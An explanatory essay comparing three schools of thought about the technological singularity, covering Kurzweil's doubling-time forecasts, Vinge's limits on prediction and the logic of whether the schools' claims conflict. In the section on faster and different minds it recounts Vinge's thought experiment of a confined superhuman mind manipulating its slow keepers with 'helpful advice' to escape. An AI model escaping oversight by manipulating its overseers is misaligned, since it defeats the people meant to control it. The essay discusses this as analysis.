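# The Three Singularity Schools and Whether Their Claims Contradict One Another

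## The 2007 essay and the question it raised

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology (in most accounts, machines more intelligent than people) would have changed human affairs beyond recognition. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, though the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in a related way in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a 2005 book. Vinge had borrowed the term from mathematics and physics. He explained in a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity disappears, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

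By 2007 people could mean quite different things by "singularity". That September Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted the meanings into three schools of thought. He presented them first in a talk in San Francisco, which Bailey (2007) covered for the magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, and then in a short essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", on the blog of the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each school he names the advocates and gives a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The exact wording matters because a single adverb can determine whether two claims contradict each other.

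### Three schools and six claims

The core claim of the accelerating change school is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. People expect roughly as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. It is faster today than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and that "we can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive", including when they will cross key thresholds such as the creation of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, along with Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, whom he marks with a question mark.

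The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. Its core claim is that humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years and have produced all social and technological progress, but that technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, through artificial intelligence or devices that connect brains to computers. The resulting future will be "weirder by far than most science fiction", different in kind from a world with better gadgets. The strong claim is that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after the creation of such a mind is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, since a person must play chess at Deep Blue's level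 to know where it would move. He lists only Vinge as an advocate and adds that this is the original meaning of the word "singularity".

The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so using technology to make minds smarter than the smartest existing humans would create a feedback loop. People with computer-augmented brains would probably use them to design the next generation of augmentation, and the smarter they became, the more intelligence they could apply to becoming smarter still. The strong claim is that this feedback runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. (With an average below one, the chain would die out.) Progress then moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the ascent "rapidly surges upward" to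 superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky adds that the surge is "not necessarily on a smooth exponential pathway", though he does not rule out a smooth path. The school's advocates are the statistician I. J. Good, who described the loop in 1965, and Yudkowsky himself, who therefore belongs to one of the schools he classifies.

Yudkowsky counts a definition of the singularity as a school only if it has premises and a conclusion, and he finds that many other definitions have neither. His example is an old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He sees nothing that would follow from there being such a moment. He also mocks a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", held by people who have heard third-hand that some nerds expect something enormous and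 unspecified.

Yudkowsky calls the three schools that pass the test logically distinct. He argues that their core claims support one another, but that their strong claims "tend to contradict each other". He complains that people mash the schools together into "Singularity paste" and so lose track of which claim they are making.

### Doubling times and degrees of intelligence

Yudkowsky illustrates the contradiction with a single case, and the case depends on exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles in equal stretches of time, however large it has become. The length of that stretch is its doubling time. If a quantity starts at x₀ and its doubling time is d, then after t years it stands at

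x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

If a computer performs one unit of work per second and its successors double in speed every two years, they will perform 32 units per second after ten years, 1,024 after twenty, and a little over a million after forty. This growth looks explosive on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. As long as the trend holds, extending the line gives the date at which the quantity will reach a given level. If the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, growth is faster than any exponential, and the extended line gives dates that are too late.

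The other term is superintelligence, which Yudkowsky glosses as minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones. Chalmers more carefully distinguishes three degrees. He uses AI for artificial intelligence of at least average human level, AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These definitions assume, as he acknowledges, that intelligence can be compared across systems. His degrees help in reading the 2007 claims, which concern different stages. The event horizon lies at AI+, the first mind smarter than any person, and the intelligence explosion claim describes how, and how fast, the world gets from AI+ to AI++.

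### The case of 2099

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky imagines someone who extends the law unchanged past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and draws conclusions about 2099. The number would double 46 times in the 92 years from 2007 to 2099, so a chip in 2099 would hold about 70 trillion times as many transistors as one in 2007.

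According to Yudkowsky, this forecaster has contradicted two schools. The strong version of the event horizon holds that nobody can make such predictions, because from some date onward minds beyond human ability will be designing the chips, and the forecaster would have to outguess them. The forecast also conflicts with the intelligence explosion, because it assumes a two-year doubling time that is based on the work of human engineers. Once smarter-than-human minds and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) take over that work, progress should run faster, and the forecast will be too low. Bailey reports that in his San Francisco talk, Yudkowsky said a mind running a million times faster than a human brain could do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. At that speed, two years of work on a new generation of chips would take about a minute if the work required only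 thinking.

Even a mild speed-up would make the forecast for 2099 far too low. Suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2050 and cuts the doubling time from two years to one. There would then be 24.5 extra doublings by 2099, and the true figure would be about 24 million times the forecast.

So believers in the event horizon object to accelerating change because it makes a forecast at all, while believers in the intelligence explosion object to the size of that forecast. Yudkowsky's thesis, however, was that all three strong claims tend to contradict each other, and he offers no argument for a contradiction between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Such an argument might start from the fact that a rapid ascent to superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens after smarter-than-human minds exist.

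He is equally brief about the other half of the thesis. He doesn't explain how the core claims support each other, though it is easy to guess. Faster technological progress should bring smarter minds sooner, and if those minds improve themselves, they should speed up technology further and make the future look stranger.

### An earlier division

In 1998, nine years before the essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had also divided the singularity into three, but had a rather different impression of how the parts fit together. He did so in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a written debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and members of a mailing list took up the discussion for two weeks that September.

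Bostrom's comment, which also appears in the published collection Brin and others (2000), separates three possible meanings of "the singularity". Verticality is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, a lower bar than Chalmers would later set for the same word. Unpredictability is a point after which people "can predict nothing", except perhaps what they can work out from physics alone. Bostrom remarks that Vinge seems to believe all three. He then asks whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed, people should say that there was no singularity or that Vinge was mistaken about its nature. He calls this a purely verbal question, but a useful one to settle. He is not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did.

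The two divisions are similar but don't match. Unpredictability is close to the strong claim of the event horizon, but it makes an exception for physics, which the word "absolutely" in that claim rules out. Verticality is only an outcome, with no smooth curve or dated forecast, and a runaway feedback loop would produce it as well as a steady trend would, perhaps better. Superintelligence is an event, and Bostrom's definition includes nothing about minds improving minds. Bostrom was listing things that might happen, and several of them can happen together. Yudkowsky was listing arguments, and he finds the conflict between their accounts of why the future will be unusual.

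Vinge partly rejected the position Bostrom had attributed to him. He considered verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. His own view was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called the second claim, in that comparative form, the mild version and still thought it very credible. His intuition also favoured a strong version, in which superhumans would be unknowable, though he admitted that he was increasingly drawn to a more level-headed view. The founder of one school had therefore already distinguished between a core claim and a strong claim within it.

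Vinge is also hard to place in a single school. In his well-known 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, he estimated when superhuman intelligence would arrive by extending the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, which is the forecasting method of the accelerating change school. He also expected an "intellectual runaway". Kurzweil is hard to place too. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft*, an introductory text built on the 2007 division, observed that many versions of the singularity are hybrids, and that Kurzweil gives AI a large part and comes close to Vinge's view on the limits of prediction.

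The division still caught on. In a footnote to a 2010 paper, Chalmers adopted it as a "useful taxonomy" and assigned the schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, though in the main text he reserves the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion. The researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, but in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) he found that the major groupings were the same three, which he credited to both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He warned that writers often conflate elements that are likely to occur in parallel but do not have to. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, also explains "singularity" through his three schools.

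### What "contradict" could mean

If Vinge could hold all three of Bostrom's claims, and Kurzweil can borrow from every school, either these writers are confused or "contradict" is too strong a word. Yudkowsky says only that the claims "tend to" contradict each other. Since logical contradiction does not come in degrees, this must mean that they contradict each other in some versions or under some added assumptions.

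Claims are jointly inconsistent when they cannot all be true. "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Ann" are jointly inconsistent, although any two of them can be true together. Yudkowsky's thesis is more demanding, since he holds that every strong claim contradicts every other. Whether claims conflict can also depend on added assumptions. A constant doubling time for transistors is consistent with the existence of very clever machines, unless we also assume that the machines will take over chip design and do it faster.

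Two claims are independent when the truth or falsity of one doesn't determine whether the other is true. Chalmers gives the example of two kinds of explosion. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent successor. In what he calls a speed explosion, machines as clever as human engineers design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that six months, so the whole endless series would fit into four years if no physical limit stopped it. Either explosion could happen without the other, but Chalmers says they "work particularly well together". One independent claim can still make another more likely without proving it. Bailey quotes Yudkowsky describing the schools this way in San Francisco: "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support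 each other."

Finally, two claims may sound opposed but differ in scope, because they are about different periods or different kinds of fact. The claims that a boy grows six centimetres a year and that his height does not change are both true if the first describes him at ten and the second at thirty. A harbourmaster can predict the height of the tide at noon a year from today but not which boats will be in the harbour. The 2099 case raises a question of scope. As Yudkowsky words it, the strong claim of accelerating change has no end date, but the only threshold he mentions is the creation of artificial intelligence, and a forecast of that date can stop there. His imaginary forecaster continues past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds to the end of the century.

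## Accelerating change: forecasting from smooth curves

Ray Kurzweil has for decades made forecasts like those of Yudkowsky's imaginary forecaster of 2099. He set out his theory in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), used it to predict dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and defended those dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He came to the subject as an inventor. In the 1970s he decided that inventions fail mostly because their timing is wrong, so he began to model how quickly electronics improve. He could then design products around the components that would exist by the time he finished.

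Kurzweil thinks most long-range forecasts go wrong because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and people extend the straight line. He likes to tell of a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the job would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress. But the rate doubles every decade, he said, so the work would fit into 25. (He gets 25 by crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end: 20 years' worth of progress, then 40, then half of 80. If the rate rises smoothly, the same work takes 30 years.)

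### From S-curves to an exponential

A single technology improves exponentially only for a limited time. Its progress follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then flattens as the technology nears some physical limit. Kurzweil's example in *celebrating* (2020), a set of essays for the 2005 book's anniversary, is the vacuum tube, which engineers kept shrinking until they could not make it any smaller without losing the vacuum.

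Computing kept improving because transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil counts five such technologies, which he calls paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's Law describes only the fifth. In the 2001 essay, he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace integrated circuits of the existing kind.

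A hypothetical example shows how S-curves can add up to an exponential. Suppose each technology can improve a hundredfold before it flattens, and every ten years a successor with a ceiling a hundred times higher takes over. The best machine available goes from 1 to 100 in the first decade, to 10,000 in the second and to a million in the third. On a logarithmic scale this is a staircase with rounded steps, which from a distance looks like a straight line with a doubling time of a year and a half. But the line is straight only because the successors arrive at regular intervals. If the third technology comes ten years late, the line goes flat for ten years. Succession explains how growth can outlast any one technology, but Kurzweil relies on feedback to explain why the growth should be regular.

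### Feedback in the equations

The model in the 2001 essay has two main quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, because better computers help people to design the next ones:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

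Putting the first equation into the second makes knowledge grow in proportion to itself:

dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, so W(t) = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

This is exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 0.69/(c₁c₂). If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years.

A feedback loop can therefore produce a perfectly smooth curve. This bears on the case of 2099, where Yudkowsky objected that a two-year doubling time assumes human engineers. In Kurzweil's equations, computers already help to design computers, and they help more as they improve. But the equations have no separate term for people, who did nearly all the thinking in the century his data cover. Nothing in the model guarantees that the constants would stay the same once machines did the thinking. The result also depends on exact proportionality. If new knowledge became harder to find, growth would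 be slower than exponential.

Kurzweil then plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. On a logarithmic scale he found that the line bends upward. The computing that a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains the bend by money: as computers become more useful, people spend more on them. If spending grows exponentially, as N₀e^(nt), the second equation becomes

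dW/dt = c₁c₂ · N₀e^(nt) · W

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The solution he prints is a slip, because its exponent rises only with the square of time, and the growth rate would then rise only in a straight line. His assumptions actually give

W(t) = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂N₀/n) · (e^(nt) − 1)]

which is doubly exponential, as he says. So is the formula that he fits to the 49 machines:

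calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

His dates come from this fitted formula, so the slip doesn't affect them. For 1900 the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours, and for 2000 it gives 2.5 billion a second. The doubling time falls from about four years to about 14 months over the century.

### From dollars to dates

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, Kurzweil also needs to estimate how much computing a brain does. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to the formula, $1,000 buys that much around 2023. The brain estimate is crude, but if a brain needs ten times as much computing, the date is only three years later. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about the 2005 book on the website tompeters.com, he gave a range of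 10^14 to 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020.

He said in that interview that without the right software, such a machine would be only a very fast calculator. He expected the software to come from the brain as well. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected models of all of them by the mid or late 2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges chatting by text could not tell the machine from a person. By that time $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing, so powerful enough hardware would have existed for years. The 2029 date is therefore mainly a forecast about brain science, since the computing curve only shows that hardware should not be the obstacle.

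On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 because the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. The cost of exceeding that a billionfold is not absurd if one accepts the curve. By the 2001 formula, $1,000 buys one humanity's worth of computing around 2049, so a billion times as much would cost a trillion dollars, less than the computer industry's annual revenue in 2005.

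In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. It allows that the number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened, but it sees no reason why the machines Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The objection seems right, because 2045 is only the year a curve crosses a round number, and no particular technology has to arrive then.

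### Machines that design machines

Kurzweil extends his curve past 2029. He writes in the 2005 book that once machines can do engineering as well as people, they will have access to their own source code and will improve it in an accelerating cycle. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who would start by inventing ways to become even more intelligent.

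This is the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion school, and Kurzweil quotes Good on it with approval. Yet he expects no break in the curve. He writes that the quickening cycle is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for accelerating innovation. Critics had told him that progress could not keep speeding up because people could not follow it. He replies that machines will take over when people can no longer keep up, so in his account self-improvement keeps the old trend going. He expects growth rates to become enormous but stay finite, with sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity.

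Kurzweil only partly accepts the event horizon school's claim that we can't predict life after the singularity. He ended his first book, written in the 1980s, with the arrival of machine intelligence because he found it hard to look any further. By 2001 he thought that people have enough power of abstraction to make "meaningful statements" about what comes after. He predicted that most experience would move into virtual reality, that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence, and that it would eventually spread through the universe. He is more guarded in his 2024 book: "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity." Even there, he expects people to merge with their machines and so become clever enough, quickly enough, to adapt. On his view, people will be able to see further ahead as they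 become more intelligent.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil's favourite success is the Human Genome Project. Around 1990, after a year's work, biochemists had sequenced one ten-thousandth of the genome, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century. But output doubled every year, and between 13 and 14 doublings are enough to get from one ten-thousandth to the whole. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

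Anyone can fit a formula to data they already have, so a harder test of Kurzweil's computing curve is how well it matched the years after he published it. According to his 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling every 16 months for about 18 years. His 2001 formula gives a factor of about 220,000 for 2005 to 2023. The doubling time should have fallen below a year, but it was longer than the one year he had reported in 2001, so growth was exponential but not doubly exponential.

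At the actual pace, a twentyfold error about the brain amounts to a delay of about six years. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, gets worse the further ahead one looks. If a forecaster expects doublings every 12 months and they come every 16, a level expected in 24 years will take 32.

Kurzweil has done worse with particular inventions. In the 2005 book he expected that in the 2020s nanotechnology devices would be able to make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nobody has built anything close. He also expected that within five to ten years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight, but the weight-loss drugs that did arrive work mainly by making people eat less. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, but in 2024 he still wrote that transistors would reach their physical limits in the future. *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*, an article on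 his press site, credits him with 86 percent accuracy over 147 predictions, but that figure is his own claim.

The strong claim of the school names one threshold in particular, the creation of artificial intelligence. Chalmers collected four dated forecasts of it, or of something like it:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Extends a hardware trend? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | No | Missed |
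| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Yes | Still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Yes | Missed, and long since withdrawn |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by about 2029 | Partly, with brain research | Still open |

The four events differ, and Good said only that his was more probable than not. Still, the table casts doubt on the idea that a smooth hardware curve can date AI by itself. Vinge and Yudkowsky relied on the same kind of trend within three years of each other, but Vinge got a 25-year window and Yudkowsky got a date that has passed. A forecaster also has to decide how much hardware is enough and what else is needed, which the curve doesn't show. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's 1996 article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware.

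Kurzweil has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI since 1999. In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reported that he stood by it. Quiggin (2026), an economist who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it came out, is unimpressed, writing in *The Singularity has been postponed* that "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Kurzweil's own date has not receded, however, and other people's forecasts have moved towards it. He reports that a 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. The consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was in the 2040s or 2050s while he was drafting his 2024 book. It had reached 2029 by May 2022 and later touched 2026, which put him, as he says, among the slow forecasters. The experts surveyed in 2018 will prove closer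 than Kurzweil only if human-level AI arrives after 2044.

### Choosing a curve and extending it

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the futurist Alexander Chislenko complained about how people choose which curves to extrapolate. They first watched population, which for a time grew faster than exponentially. When it slowed, they turned to energy consumption, which slowed too, then to expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought that people pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak, and that all of history then looks like preparation for it. He said that a projection without an analysis of the mechanism is only a mental exercise, and recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

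Kurzweil does offer a mechanism, and his computing curve starts in the nineteenth century and kept rising for two decades after he published it, so it can withstand the giraffe objection. Chislenko's complaint is a stronger objection to another of Kurzweil's graphs, which shows the time between great events shrinking steadily from the first cells to the World Wide Web. To show that he had not picked the events to suit himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But modern lists can share a bias. People know more about recent times and so name more events from them, which alone would make the gaps shrink towards the present.

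The physicist Theodore Modis, who sorted those lists into 28 clusters of events, concluded the opposite. He argued that natural growth follows S-curves, so the acceleration of change must level off. Early data cannot show which view is right, because a standard S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential it initially followed, a gap too small to see on a graph that covers many powers of ten.

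Kurzweil replies that such ceilings apply to individual technologies. Rabbits in Australia multiply until they run out of food, but innovation supplies its own resources, since each generation of tools helps to create the next. He grants that matter and energy limit computing, but does not expect to reach that limit this century. His reply works only if another technology is always within reach, and four successful transitions do not guarantee a fifth. The longer doubling time since 2005 could be an early sign of levelling off, though it fits a plain exponential just as well. A forecast of human-level AI in 2029 needs the curve to last only until then, so Modis's objection threatens the 2045 date much more.

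Chalmers doubts that the curve measures the right thing, because the history of AI suggests to him that software is the biggest bottleneck. In 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Chislenko had made the same point, arguing that if programmers can model a small insect's intelligence today, computers a million times more powerful will give them "a lot of very fast insects".

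Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not sufficient, but more hardware can make a weak method work. He describes the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that looked for proofs by combining axioms. A proof of twenty steps, with ten possible axioms at each step, has 10^20 possible combinations. If each took one operation to check, a 1959 computer would have needed about 30 million years, while a 2023 Google cloud machine would need four seconds. Chalmers's point still holds, because a proof of forty steps has 10^40 combinations, too many for the 2023 machine to check.

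The software did improve, though not in the way Kurzweil thought most likely. His 2001 essay called copying the design of the brain "the most compelling scenario", but it also mentioned a second approach, training large neural networks (programs loosely inspired by brain cells) and having them read the world's books and documents. Language models came from this second approach, which takes enormous amounts of computing, so cheap hardware helped to ease the bottleneck that Chalmers had identified. Even experts underestimated the speed of progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies AI and cognitive science at MIT, thought that machines able to describe a picture were at least two decades away, but Google presented one the following month.

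Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, but his date now looks more likely to be right.

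## Event horizon: superhuman minds as a limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge argued that once something smarter than people exists, it will be the main cause of what happens next, and people will lose most of their ability to predict what comes after. He thought that even a forecaster who got the date of human-level AI exactly right would have no idea what the world would be like ten years later, and that better data would not help. He came to this view as a fiction writer, years before he called it a singularity.

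### The story nobody could write

Vinge's first sale to an American magazine, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters raise to the human level. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once tried something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge wrote that he had extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and had fallen into an abyss. In a passage that the online reference page *Vinge law* reproduces, he advised keeping supermen offstage, or showing them as children or in disguise.

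Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He followed this with a January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the article's main passage. Vinge writes that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a turning point as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He thought this already troubled some science fiction writers. A writer setting a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

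Ten years later Vinge made the point more generally. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even an empire confined to the solar system seemed like something only post-human beings would build. In a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said authors can avoid this problem by inventing a huge disaster or by limiting how far technology can progress, as he did with the galactic zones in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

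Vinge also told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress mostly run into this problem independently. If so, that is some evidence of a limit on prediction, because these writers extrapolate carefully for a living and all got stuck at the same point. But a novelist needs much more than a forecaster does, because a novel must have characters whom readers can follow, and, as Vinge remarked, neither he nor his audience is post-human. That nobody can write a superhuman character's story is good evidence that nobody can imagine his thoughts, but weaker evidence that nobody can foresee anything about the world he lives in.

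### Models of a human world

Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium and also published in a magazine as *Technological Singularity*, describes the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". All the models people use to forecast technology and society describe a world in which people do the inventing and deciding. Vinge put the change most simply in 2001, when he told the magazine *Locus* that "the creative impetus would not be from us". Economists can estimate how quickly a new machine will spread because they have records of how people designed and bought earlier machines. If other minds take over both jobs, those records no longer describe whoever is designing and buying the machines.

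Von Neumann had worried that ordinary progress might become too fast to live with. Vinge instead considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The argument gives people a good reason to distrust their old models, but it doesn't show that they could never build new ones. Vinge allowed for new models in the 1980s, when he called the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", in a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on LessWrong. To argue for a permanent limit, he needed a reason why people would fail to find those models, and for that he used a comparison with animals.

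### The view from the animal kingdom

The 1993 essay's comparison with animals is about speed. Animals adapt and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Natural selection tries things out on real creatures, and the ones that fail die. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. This may be a good reason to expect very rapid change, but it is not yet a reason to think that people couldn't understand the change.

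Vinge used the same comparison for that purpose in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He called the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom the closest analogy to the singularity, and said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". More data would do little to help a chimpanzee predict the stock market, because it has no concept of a share. If superhumans exceed people as people exceed chimpanzees, people will lack the concepts they need to state a correct forecast.

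The analogy works only if the next gap in intelligence is of the same kind as the last one, which is hard for the less intelligent side to establish. Robin Hanson doubted it in the 1998 debate, where Vinge softened his wording and admitted that he had no "killer argument" in reply.

### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge's 1993 essay draws a distinction that helps here, while arguing with the engineer Eric Drexler, who hoped that people could keep superhuman machines locked up and use their results safely. Vinge supposes that you are confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. You could spend five years planning your escape while less than three minutes passed for them. He has little doubt that you would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

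He calls this fast thinking weak superhumanity. The prisoner has an ordinary human mind that runs very fast, and would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. Vinge finds it hard to say exactly what that would be like, so he asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to ..." Presumably it would not, but he adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, so the difference lies in how a mind works rather than how fast it runs.

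Only strong superhumanity clearly supports a limit on prediction. A weakly superhuman mind has thoughts that a person could also have, given enough time. If it thought a million times faster than a person, a person would need 114 years to retrace an hour of its thinking, so any forecast would arrive far too late. But many people could share the work, and they could follow the reasoning afterwards and learn from it. Extra time would not help people predict a strongly superhuman mind, just as the thousand years do not help the dog.

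The dog shows that such differences in quality exist below the human level, but Vinge offers no proof that they also exist above it. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. He expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them. These predictions are fairly detailed given that he had just described an opaque wall across the future, but they concern what such minds would be like and hardly touch on what they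 would do.

### The Deep Blue argument

In the 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky reduces the school's strong claim to three sentences and a chess computer. Written out with its unstated steps, the argument runs:

1. To know where a chess player will move, a person must play at that player's level.
2. The same is true outside chess: to know what a mind will do, a person must be at least as smart as that mind.
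3. No human is as smart as a superhuman mind.
4. So no human can know what a superhuman mind will do.
5. What happens after the creation of such a mind depends on what it does.
6. If people cannot know what a mind will do, they cannot predict anything that depends on it.
7. So the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable.

The chess premise is strong because a weak player who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play those moves herself and would no longer be a weak player. The third line is true by definition, at least of people as they are now, and the fifth restates Vinge's view that the smartest minds will drive events.

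The first five lines of the argument show only that people can't write down a superhuman mind's actions in advance. Line 6 adds that they can't predict any of the consequences of those actions either, large or small, and the word "absolutely" in the conclusion depends on this step. Anyone who accepts the first five lines and still hopes to forecast something about that future has to reject line 6.

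Deep Blue is also a slightly awkward example because it was superhuman mainly in the weak sense. It examined some 200 million positions a second. A person following its program by hand, at one position a second, would eventually find the move that Deep Blue chose in three minutes, but it would take more than a thousand years. The person's difficulty is therefore only a lack of time. A limit that no amount of time could remove would require a mind that is superhuman in Vinge's strong sense.

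It is also unclear how far Vinge would have accepted line 7. "Absolutely" is Yudkowsky's word, and Vinge's own claims varied in strength. In 1995 he called the future "completely unknowable", but in 1998 he defended the milder claim that it would only be harder to understand than past advances. In 2003 he told Blaschke that it was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", but in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* he called it "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The strong claim fairly describes what he said in 1995 and 2003 but overstates what he said in 1998 and 2005.

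### Three ideas in one essay

Vinge did not treat the wall as a rival to the other two schools' ideas. The 1993 essay contains all three.

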